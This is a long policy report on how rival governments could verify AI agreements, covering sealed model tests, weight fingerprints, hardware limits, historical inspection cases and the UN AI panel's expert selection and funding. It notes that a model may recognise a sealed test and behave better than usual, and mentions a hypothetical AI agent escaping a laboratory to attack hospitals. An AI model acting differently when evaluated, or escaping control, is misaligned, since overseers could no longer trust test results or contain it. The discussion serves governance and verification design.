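1. The developer and the body agree on the test program, the pass mark and the answer it will release. The model passes if it gets no more than 100 of 500 questions right.
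2. The developer commits to its model by handing over a fingerprint of the weights and of the software that runs them, including any safety filters. The body commits to its questions in the same way, so it cannot change them later to get the answer it wants.
3. Both sides load their encrypted files into a secure environment, which checks them against the fingerprints and runs the test.
4. The environment releases a signed statement that the model with this fingerprint passed or failed. It does not release the score or the model's answers, which might contain dangerous instructions.
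5. After release, the body asks the developer's computers at random times to sign the fingerprint of the model they are running. If it matches, customers are using the model that passed.

A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but many answers together can reveal a lot. Twenty are enough to pick out one number from about a million, so a dishonest assessor could use a series of "tests" to find out, say, how much data the developer used in training. The developer therefore needs to read the test program before it runs. The body also needs to limit how often a developer can try again, because a developer with unlimited attempts could keep adjusting the model until it passed, without removing the dangerous ability the test was meant to detect.

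The fingerprint is also stricter than most developers would like, because fixing a minor fault changes it as much as replacing the whole model does. Scher and Thiergart report that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. They suggest that secure records could show that the released version differs from the tested one by only a few changes. But a small change can matter a great deal, since people can cheaply strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

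A sealed test is also a poor way to investigate something unexpected, because its program is fixed. METR's investigators at OpenAI, by contrast, asked for more transcripts. Scher and Thiergart think evaluations that need white-box access might be better done by human inspectors in a data centre that both sides have secured. Sealing the test does not stop a model from recognising it and behaving better than usual.

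### Which of these methods are ready?

Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated in November 2024 how long it would take to develop each method. They assumed that the cheater might be a government with plenty of money and expertise.

| Method | What it could help to show | Estimated time to develop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips have stayed where they were | None, but inspectors need to get in |
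| Slow connections between groups of chips | The groups are not training a large model together | Less than 1 year |
| Matching fingerprints from secure environments | The tested model is the one in use | 1–4 years |
| Re-running parts of the training | The developer trained the model as it claims | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors attached to AI chips | The chips are doing only permitted work | 2–5 years |

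These are rough guesses, and some of the methods may not last. Slow connections would hinder training because today's training methods need thousands of chips to exchange large amounts of data, while answering users' questions takes far fewer chips. If developers learn to train models over slow connections, limits on connection speed will stop working.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, after a literature review and 18 expert interviews. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, and sensors such as power meters. They expect that governments could get round all three until researchers make substantial progress.

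The other three layers are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. These could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. A secret project with a few loyal employees might never produce a whistleblower, and some people lie convincingly in interviews.

Companies already sell AI chips with secure environments that protect customers' data, but these environments are not ready for use between rival governments. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia, the leading AI chip maker, did not design its version to withstand advanced physical attacks. A government that wanted to cheat would have the chips in its own territory and could attack them for as long as it liked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still classed secure environments as needing research and development before regulators or treaty bodies could rely on them.

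Until then, physical access can often replace the missing technology. An inspector could watch the developer's own staff run an evaluation, or the two sides could jointly guard a small data centre and do the sensitive checks there. Scher and Thiergart suggest inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country. These arrangements expose more secrets than a sealed test would, so companies would probably want limits like those of managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

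A draft treaty from the same institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would also rely on human inspectors at first. They would have continuing physical access to AI chips until tamper-resistant devices were ready to take over some of the work. The treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. A limit that low would probably affect many universities and small companies. Studies of whether such schemes are technically possible do not always cover whether anyone would accept them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for instance, explicitly leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

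### A second model, a doctored chip and a vague question

A developer could follow the virology protocol honestly and still keep a more dangerous model for its own use. Every fingerprint would match, because the inspectors would see only the declared model. Iraq did much the same when it accounted for its declared uranium and enriched more in secret.

Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden computers as a separate task from checking the declared ones, and warn that a cheat will exploit the weakest check. A large secret training run needs thousands of chips, so tracking chips gives inspectors a reasonable chance of noticing one. Running a finished model can take far fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies might notice a powerful hidden model from its effects on the economy or the armed forces. They think a model used only for hacking or AI research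 would be harder to notice, though a rival may fear these uses most.

The signed statements are also only as reliable as the chips that produce them. Each chip has a secret key for signing, and anyone who extracts the key can sign whatever they like. A manufacturer could also build in a weakness. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which concluded that no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Finding the flaw later would not help much, since a software update can't repair it. Chinese and American officials would have reason to worry about such flaws in each other's chips.

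Mathematical proofs could replace some of this trust in hardware, but they have problems too. Zero-knowledge proofs are meant to show that an AI model really produced a given output, yet Kimpson and colleagues cite research showing that a "hollow" model can pass them with little computation.

Even perfect hardware could only check a claim that the two sides had already defined. It could check whether a model got more than 100 of 500 questions right, but not whether the model is safe, because that question has no definite answer. Baker and colleagues accept that rules about test scores or computing power may fail to capture what governments want to prevent, and recommend reviewing them regularly. A developer that knows the threshold can also aim to stay just below it, like the owner who knows how much plutonium a warhead must contain. Warhead inspectors can avoid this problem by comparing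 each object with a genuine weapon. AI inspectors can't do the same, because there is no model that everyone agrees is safe to use as a reference, and any new model would differ from it anyway.

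## How can rival governments accept evidence that one of them supplied?

Sealed tests and fingerprints can check only what a developer declares. A government is more likely to learn of a hidden data centre or an unreported model from a satellite, an intercepted message or a defector, and intelligence services control most such evidence. An international body that refuses their help will miss much of what a state hides. If it accepts their help, the accused state can claim, perhaps correctly, that the body is serving that state's enemies.

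### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

In 1991 the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and usually kept paying their salaries. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane, and Israeli intelligence later helped it interpret the photographs.

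This help played a part in exposing Iraq's biological weapons programme. In early 1995 Iraq still denied that it had ever made biological weapons. UNSCOM had learned, partly from other governments, that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In July Iraq admitted that it had produced germs and toxins in bulk. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August, it admitted putting them into weapons.

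UNSCOM then began to investigate how Iraq hid documents and equipment from inspectors. From 1996, some inspectors carried scanners that recorded the radio traffic of the units that moved these items. Those units also protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could help someone locate him as well as hidden weapons.

American newspapers reported in January 1999 that the United States had used the inspections to spy on Iraq. In March the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden equipment in UNSCOM's remote camera system without telling UNSCOM's leaders, to intercept military messages unrelated to UNSCOM's work. American officials acknowledged that they had helped UNSCOM to eavesdrop but denied using UNSCOM to undermine the Iraqi government. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had resigned in August 1998, complained that the United States had taken over the listening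 operation and shared little of what it heard.

By then UNSCOM had lost its access. Its head, Richard Butler, had withdrawn the inspectors in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The targets included the security units that UNSCOM had been studying. Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years while lying to them about its weapons. Now it had evidence for part of the charge, and it never let UNSCOM return.

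The Security Council set up UNMOVIC as UNSCOM's successor in December 1999, with Russia, China and France abstaining. Its inspectors were UN employees who could not take instructions from governments. The UN paid for them out of Iraqi oil revenue, which had also covered some of UNSCOM's costs in its last years. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, still let governments supply intelligence and suggest places to look, but he did not want to give them private reports in return.

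UNMOVIC, the UN weapons inspection body led by Hans Blix, carried out 731 inspections in Iraq between November 2002 and March 2003. Blix later said that his inspectors had found something at only three of the sites that intelligence agencies suggested, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. Following up a tip also tests the reliability of the agency that gave it, so these results should have made governments doubt their intelligence. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and American investigators who then searched the country found no stockpiles of these weapons.

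UNMOVIC's independence gave Iraq less reason to call it a front for American spies. But the US government still trusted its own intelligence agencies more, even though UNMOVIC's reports were more accurate.

### Seismologists who measured together

Scientists from the Cold War rivals instead collected and studied evidence on nuclear testing together. In the summer of 1958, experts from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to work out whether monitors could detect a secret test. Within eight weeks they agreed on a design for a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships, backed by visits to the sites of suspicious events. They expected this system to have a good chance of identifying explosions as small as one to five kilotons, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

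President Eisenhower responded the day after the conference ended by offering to negotiate a test ban, and talks opened that October. But the experts had based their conclusions about underground tests largely on a single American explosion. New American tests that autumn suggested that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and an American physicist calculated that a country could muffle a secret test by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern. Soviet officials suspected that the United States was using the new data to back out. A second meeting of experts, in late 1959, ended in open disagreement.

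The experts had no agreed procedure for revising their conclusions, so new data from one side looked like a political move. They also could not agree on how many inspections were enough. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests.

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts, which lasted much longer because it had a narrower task. It worked on instruments, data formats and communication links, and had no mandate to judge whether verification was good enough for a treaty. In its first large trial, in 1984, countries mostly exchanged measurements that their own analysts had made, such as a wave's arrival time. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged the recordings themselves, so anyone could redo the analysis. When governments began to negotiate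 a complete test ban in 1994, 18 years after the group was created, they had a tested design for the monitoring network, although the group had not persuaded them to want a ban.

A private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged the boldest of these projects in a May 1986 agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. By July American seismologists were taking measurements in Kazakhstan, at the first of three stations within about 200 km of the main Soviet test site. The Soviet Union had suspended testing at the time, but when it resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during each test.

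They could still study how the ground carried waves, using earthquakes and, later, chemical explosions of known size. The hard rock transmitted vibrations very well, which suggested that nearby stations could detect quite small explosions. This finding was also relevant to an American accusation that Soviet tests had exceeded an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. American estimates drew on experience in Nevada, where the ground absorbs more of the energy. An explosion of the same size would produce a stronger signal in Kazakhstan, so someone who did not allow enough for the difference could mistake a test within the limit for a violation.

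The Reagan administration kept testing, though supporters of a test ban in Congress cited the project as proof that Moscow would accept American instruments on Soviet soil. In 1988 each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Two years later they agreed on verification rules that let the 150-kiloton treaty they had signed in 1974 take effect.

### The missing records from Wuhan

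In the search for the origin of COVID-19, China was the state under investigation, and it held data that it did not share. In January 2021, 17 international experts went to Wuhan, the Chinese city with the first known outbreak, to work with 17 Chinese experts on a study that the World Health Organization (WHO) had convened. China had negotiated the terms of the study, and Chinese scientists had done most of the underlying research.

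The visitors asked for anonymised records of the 174 people known to have caught the disease in December 2019, but received summaries instead. With the records, they might have seen whether investigators had looked for early cases mainly among people linked to a food market, which would have made the market look more important than it was.

The joint report, published in March 2021, rated spread through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely" and a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the laboratory theory needed more investigation and that the team had struggled to get raw data. The United States and 13 other governments also complained about access. The leader of the international team, Peter Ben Embarek, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to discuss the laboratory theory only if the report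 recommended no specific studies of it. In July, China rejected WHO's plan for a second phase, which would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

WHO then appointed a standing advisory group with experts from many countries. In June 2025 the group concluded that most of the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals, but that it could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident. China had not handed over hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions in its laboratories. One member resigned shortly before publication, and three others asked to have their names removed.

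A laboratory accident would embarrass the Chinese government, but so would an outbreak caused by a trade in wild animals that officials had failed to control. The government might hide records in either case, so outsiders can infer less about the outbreak's origin from the refusals than they might think. WHO also asked other governments for the intelligence reports behind their suspicions of a laboratory leak, so the group depended on secretive states on both sides of the argument.

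The advisory group was more candid than the joint study about what it did not know. It was also more independent, but it could not replace the missing records, and governments continued to disagree about the virus's origin. In April 2025, for example, the White House was promoting the laboratory theory while a Chinese government white paper suggested that the virus might have emerged in the United States.

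### Who would steer an AI assessor?

American officials worry that authoritarian governments could steer an international body on AI. When the UN appointed its AI panel in February 2026, the American delegate warned against regulating technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). A government that sees an assessment body as part of that competition will expect its rivals to do the same.

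The Wuhan study gives this worry some support. China did not need a majority on the team to obtain a joint report it could accept, because it controlled the laboratories, the hospital records and the terms of the visit. Control of the evidence is therefore a more important source of influence than the number of Chinese and Russian seats on the UN panel. By that measure, the United States could steer an AI assessor more easily than China could, because most of the leading developers are American and the US government has already shown that it can cut off foreign users overnight. Staying out of a body would not protect the United States from Chinese influence either, since it would leave fewer people inside to object.

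China's government makes the reverse complaint. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China issued in 2023, opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". The complaint has some basis. China was not a founding member of the network of government testing institutes, and tests written by a few countries will tend to cover the harms and languages those countries care about. The complaint also serves China's interests, because the initiative's objection to obstruction applies to American limits on AI chip sales.

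The two governments sound closer on the risks themselves. Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in November 2026 that they should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But two months earlier, China's Foreign Ministry rejected calls from American AI companies for a slowdown and warned against "spreading panic", the Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reported.

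DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* describes a forum in Hong Kong where several Chinese advisers opposed a slowdown but favoured working with the United States on safety. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, wanted restrictions to target systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Incident reports would give an assessor some evidence, but neither proposal, as reported, would let a foreigner examine a Chinese model.

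### A hotline without agreed rules

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, to discuss the risks of AI. The current talks began in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led an exchange on AI in New York during trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry said this was the first such exchange under the two countries' mechanism for trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected to cover both open-weight and closed models.

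Days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differed slightly in wording. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November". The Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place "in November".

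Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing methods is a modest step, similar to the early work of the Group of Scientific Experts, and doesn't require either country to show the other a model.

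Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this promise appears in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese account of the meeting mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

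It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, a commentary by Gilad Abiri (2026) in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described it as due that month and suggested that the exchange should next address what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither government appears to have announced since then that it happened. The Shenzhen summit may have counted as the exchange, or officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting.

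The incident channel also lacks basic rules. As of mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country.

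Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government that receives an alert will want to know which it is facing. If China warned that an AI agent had escaped from a Chinese laboratory and was attacking American hospitals, American officials could easily believe that the agent was Chinese, because the admission would embarrass China. They would find it much harder to believe that the escape was an accident, since a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. They would want the laboratory's logs, but China would be reluctant to send them because they would contain details of the model.

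### Four ways to share the evidence

Both governments could reduce their dependence on each other's word in several ways.

| Arrangement | What a doubtful government gains | Where it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel tests | A result from its own experts | It needs access to the rival's model, and an undeclared model stays hidden |
| Shared raw data | The chance to redo the analysis | The data may contain secrets, and the owner may leave things out |
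| Mixed teams | Its own people in the room | The team may bargain over its conclusions |
| A joint body that passes everything to both powers | The same evidence that its rival has | Each power learns the other's secrets, and other countries may learn little |

Parallel tests would work best if the two sides could also compare their questions. In a hypothetical example, an American and a Chinese team each write 200 dangerous requests and give all 400 to a Chinese model. It refuses 190 of the Chinese requests but only 140 of the American ones. A gap this large would almost never occur by chance. The developer might have seen the Chinese requests and trained the model to refuse them, or the American ones might be harder to recognise as dangerous.

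The teams could find out by putting the same requests to an open-weight model that both can run at home. If that model refuses the two sets about equally often, that strengthens the suspicion of training. If it shows a similar gap, the wording of the requests probably explains the result. The open-weight model would serve the same purpose as the chemical explosions of known size in Kazakhstan, which the seismologists used to learn how their instruments responded there.

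A host country could alter raw data before sharing it. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States worked on this problem for seismic stations during the Cold War. Encrypting the recordings would stop the host from changing them, but the host would then worry that the instrument was sending out other secrets. The researchers proposed leaving the recordings readable and having a sealed instrument add a digital signature, which would no longer match if anyone changed the data. An AI company's computers could similarly sign logs as they write them. The signatures would show that nobody had altered the logs later, but not that the company had logged everything. AI logs also reveal much more than seismic recordings, so a rival would probably see only a selection, and both sides would have to agree on who chooses it.

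Mixed teams need rules that the Wuhan study lacked. Half of that study's members came from China, the country under question, and the team had to negotiate a joint text. A mixed team assessing AI could let each member publish a dissent and let each side keep a copy of the data it used. Members could then disagree publicly without stopping the work.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go furthest in giving the United States and China control over the evidence. They would be the first members of the treaty's governing council. The treaty would also support each country's own efforts to verify compliance, so that neither had to rely entirely on the joint technical body. If that body passed everything it learned to both countries, it could not secretly pass information to only one of them, as UNSCOM reportedly did.

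This would suit two rivals that both have strong intelligence services. But each would receive details of the other's data centres that could help it steal technology or plan an attack. Iran makes the same objection to nuclear inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Other countries would also have to trust the two powers not to overlook each other's violations. Japan or Brazil, for example, might reasonably ask for some of the raw data or a place on the inspection teams.

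Intelligence would still be useful under any of these arrangements if inspectors treated it as UNMOVIC did, as a suggestion of where to look. For example, an American satellite might photograph unusual cooling equipment at a Chinese warehouse. China would not have to accept the American interpretation of the picture, but if inspectors found thousands of undeclared AI chips inside, they could report what they had seen themselves. The inspectors would need the right to enter the building, and the United States would have to accept that a visit might prove its analysts wrong.

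## Who should choose the experts, and who should pay for the work?

Whoever picks the experts or pays for the work can influence the findings without editing the text. A government that wins places for its scientists on a mixed team still has to accept the team's other members.

### Three ways to fill a seat

Governments can nominate the experts, as more than 30 countries and organisations did for the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Each government then has someone it trusts on the panel, but it may choose that person for loyalty. It can also refuse to nominate anyone. In 2025, the United States nominated no authors for the next IPCC assessment, so a group of American universities used its right as an observer organisation to nominate scientists instead.

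An international secretariat can compare all the candidates and build a balanced team. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, chooses its experts this way. But its staff deliberate in private, and governments have to trust them.

Scientific bodies can also choose the experts. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* describes how academies of science, medicine and engineering around the world nominate members for the Partnership's study panels. Academies judge research better than ministries do, but they tend to favour established professors. Many of the people who test frontier models work at companies or small nonprofits instead. Some academies also depend on the state. Russia's president, for instance, has to confirm the head of the Russian Academy of Sciences.

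The UN AI panel combines the first two methods. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's open call ran from September to October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications, about 65 per seat, from more than 140 countries. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General Guterres had to give "due consideration" to government nominees when he drew up his list of 40 for the General Assembly. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

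Governments had argued over how much say they should have. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, recalls that developing countries, which he represented in the negotiations, wanted a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Under draft text that the business group ICC (2025) commented on, the Assembly would have elected a separate advisory committee of 40, with the same number of members from each region. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting such a committee approve the final report and amend its wording by a two-thirds majority. The founding resolution dropped the committee, so governments got a single vote on a finished list of experts.

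Ukraine objected only to Andrei Neznamov, the Russian with links to a state-owned bank, but had to abstain on all 40 names because they were put to a single vote. Separate votes would have avoided this, but they would have created a worse problem, because rival governments could have organised majorities against each other's scientists. It would have been better to decide, before anyone applied, which jobs disqualify a candidate.

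The United States complained about the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, AP reported. The UN did publish its criteria, the number of applicants and the names of the reviewing offices. But its account leaves out how the reviewers compared candidates and how much a government's nomination counted, so the complaint has some merit. The UN could publish its scoring rules without naming the people it rejected. That might not have won over the United States, which also objected to the panel's mandate.

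### What the membership list shows

Eleven of the panel's 40 members work for a technology company or a bank that develops AI, or have founded or run a technology firm, according to the biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. Others hold government posts.

| Tie | Members |
| --- | --- |
| Job at a large American technology company | Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Maximilian Nickel (Meta), Silvio Savarese (Salesforce), Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft) |
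| Job at a state-owned bank that develops AI | Andrei Neznamov (Sberbank) |
| Founded a large Chinese cloud company | Jian Wang (Alibaba Cloud) |
| Founded or runs a smaller technology firm | Tuka Alhanai, Awa Bousso Dramé, Vukosi Marivate, Román Orús, Piotr Sankowski |
| Government post or national programme | Qinghua Lu (Australia's science agency), Yutaka Matsuo (chairs an AI committee under Japan's Cabinet Office), Leslie Teo (AI Singapore) |

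Google and Meta employ members of the panel and develop AI models that the panel may have to discuss. None of the listed members works at OpenAI or Anthropic.

The limit on nationality restricts less than it seems to. Only two members count as American, but at least nine others hold posts at American universities or companies. The member listed as Iranian, for example, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, the most the affiliation rule allows. Nationality therefore doesn't reliably show who could put pressure on an expert. An employer or a government that controls the expert's visa might have more influence than the expert's home country.

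Every candidate had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that readers of the July report could not see any of these declarations, but stressed that this was not evidence of capture. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, has a searchable public database of its experts' declarations. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential but has a standing committee review them.

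*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Four days earlier, the panel had published its critical brief on the attack by OpenAI's agents. The brief is hard to see as a favour to OpenAI, though a sceptic could argue that it helped a competitor. If the panel had published its members' declarations at the start, readers could have weighed any ties recorded there before reading the findings.

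### The weedkiller that was and wasn't a probable carcinogen

The best-known recent dispute over experts' interests began in March 2015, when 17 scientists met at IARC in Lyon to review glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. They classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". They found sufficient evidence that it caused cancer in laboratory animals, but only limited evidence that it did so in people, mostly from studies of farm workers with non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

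In November 2015 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in humans. In May 2016 a joint meeting of experts from the WHO and the UN's food agency found that people were unlikely to get cancer from traces of it in their food. The US Environmental Protection Agency also considered glyphosate unlikely to be carcinogenic.

People often explain the disagreement by distinguishing hazard from risk. A substance is a hazard if it can cause cancer under some circumstances, while the risk depends on how much of it people encounter. IARC assesses hazards, and its categories rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger, which is why processed meat is in the same top category as plutonium. IARC could therefore be right about glyphosate even if the traces in bread are harmless. Readers could misunderstand an AI panel in the same way if it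 reported that a model can help someone make a virus and they took this to mean that an attack was likely.

However, this explains only part of the dispute, because the European authority assessed the hazard too. IARC considers only published or publicly available studies, while the European authority also had unpublished ones that manufacturers had submitted. IARC looked at commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate, and the two bodies used different statistical tests on some of the same animal experiments.

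Critics then accused both sides of being compromised. Christopher Portier, an American statistician who had advised the IARC meeting, agreed within weeks to work for lawyers who were preparing to sue Monsanto, the main manufacturer. The meeting's chairman had known of unpublished data from a large study of American farm workers that showed no clear link to cancer. Documents from the lawsuits showed that Monsanto employees had helped write papers published under other scientists' names. In late 2025, a journal retracted one of these papers, an influential review from 2000. The chairman of the 2016 joint meeting held a senior position at an institute that had received money from Monsanto, though he denied any conflict of interest.

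IARC's rules dealt with some of this. Scientists with a conflict of interest could attend as "invited specialists", who answer questions but do not write the evaluation or help decide the classification. Portier had this status because he had worked for an environmental group. IARC let Monsanto send an observer. But the rules did not stop Portier from taking related work after the meeting. The chairman followed the rules when he left out the unpublished data, since IARC wants outsiders to be able to check its evidence.

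Declarations of interests by the experts at these meetings could not have revealed Monsanto's hidden role in the published papers. The UN AI panel has a similar weakness. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel warns about developers testing their own models but draws heavily on evidence from developers. It would help if the panel stated, for each important finding, who produced the evidence and who paid for it.

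### Exclude them, restrict them or hire them

Governments had the dispute over glyphosate and others like it in mind when they negotiated a new intergovernmental panel on chemicals, waste and pollution. Environmental scientists and campaigners wanted to keep people with financial ties to the chemical industry from writing its assessments. Industry groups replied that this would deprive the panel of people who knew how factories worked. In June 2025, after three years of talks, governments agreed in Uruguay to create the panel. They agreed that it should have a conflict-of-interest policy but left its member governments to adopt the detailed rules later.

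The dilemma is sharper for AI because anyone who has helped train a frontier model has almost certainly worked for a developer, and Oweke notes that industry also funds much of the academic research. Without these people, a panel may misunderstand the technology, but if they dominate it, governments may not believe its findings.

The EU excludes company employees from the scientific panel that helps it enforce the AI Act. In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) ruled out anyone who was an employee or contractor of an AI provider, both when they applied and during their term. It still found 60 experts, most of them academics, which suggests that a panel can do without company employees. The Commission publishes the experts' declarations of interest and has them sign a confidentiality pledge. The comparison with the UN is imperfect, though, because the European experts advise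 an office that can demand documents from developers. If the UN panel excluded company employees, it would lose their knowledge without gaining any right to the companies' records.

Exclusion also leaves other possible conflicts of interest. The European panel includes Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, and a former employee of any company may still own its shares or have left on bad terms. Article 68 of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the EU's AI Office to actively manage conflicts as well as publish the experts' declarations of interests.

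Recusal, where experts disclose an interest and step aside from the relevant discussion, works well if the interest is narrow. An engineer on the ozone panel whose employer made one refrigerant could sit out a decision about it. But an employee of Google DeepMind would have to leave whenever the UN panel discussed Google's models, and arguably OpenAI's too, since Google gains if a competitor looks unsafe. The employee would then miss much of the panel's work on frontier models.

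IARC's invited specialists are a better model for these cases. Company engineers could explain how training works and point out technical mistakes, while people without a current stake wrote the conclusions. Both groups would need to publish their interests, and the writers could agree not to work for a developer, or for lawyers suing one, for a year or two afterwards. The panel would also have to distinguish an interest from an opinion, because governments could otherwise try to disqualify anyone who had called AI dangerous or safe. The IPCC's policy does not treat a strong view as a conflict if the expert has nothing to gain from it.

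A third approach is to employ the experts full time, as the IAEA does with its inspectors. Salaried staff can work under an enforceable duty of secrecy, which makes it easier to show them confidential material. But AI companies pay far more than the UN, and technical knowledge goes out of date quickly. Staff who expect to return to industry may also hesitate to offend a future employer. A verification body seems to need permanent staff anyway, because part-time academics can't guard a data centre or carry out inspections at short notice.

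The UN panel has very little of this support. Its July report credits three people with editing and drafting. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says they answer to its members on content and to the United Nations University on administration. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government, but a panel of 40 busy people relies heavily on whoever prepares the drafts. The head of the UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat, although Oweke writes that governments did not want that office to run it, because UN agencies compete for influence over AI policy.

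### Dues, gifts and a generous host

An organisation funded by assessed dues bills each member for a fixed share of the budget, so in principle no member can demand favours for paying. In practice, a large member can pay late. The United States, which is billed for 22% of the UN's regular budget, can withhold almost two years of dues and keep its vote in the General Assembly, because under the UN Charter a state loses that vote only when its arrears reach two years' contributions.

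The UN panel was meant to get its secretariat from the UN's existing resources. When Guterres presented the members in February 2026, a journalist pointed out that the UN had no money and was talking of running out in July. He replied that he had "no doubt" there would be funding, according to a UN transcript.

Voluntary gifts paid for the panel's work. The July report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on a technology fortune, and acknowledges that the panel could not have done its job without them. The resolution requires the UN to make such contributions public. Tucker and colleagues found the donors' names in the report but no amounts or conditions, so readers cannot tell how badly losing one donor would affect the panel. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, disclosed that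 it had also received Omidyar money.

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report and has paid for much of the work. A single host can move quickly, and the first interim report appeared about six months after the Bletchley summit. But the host can end the project in one budget round, and other governments may wonder what it gets in return. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) describes a £720,000 contract that Britain planned to award without competition to Mila, the Canadian institute founded by the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio. The first reason the government gave was Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio as chair. He also sits on the advisory board of a British research programme that funds a project he leads, and is a member of the EU's scientific panel.

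None of this shows that money changed a finding. Kahl asks who checks the roles as a whole, since each institution may manage its own part properly without looking at the rest. The three bodies could at least publish one joint list of Bengio's positions and funding.

### What happens when a large member leaves

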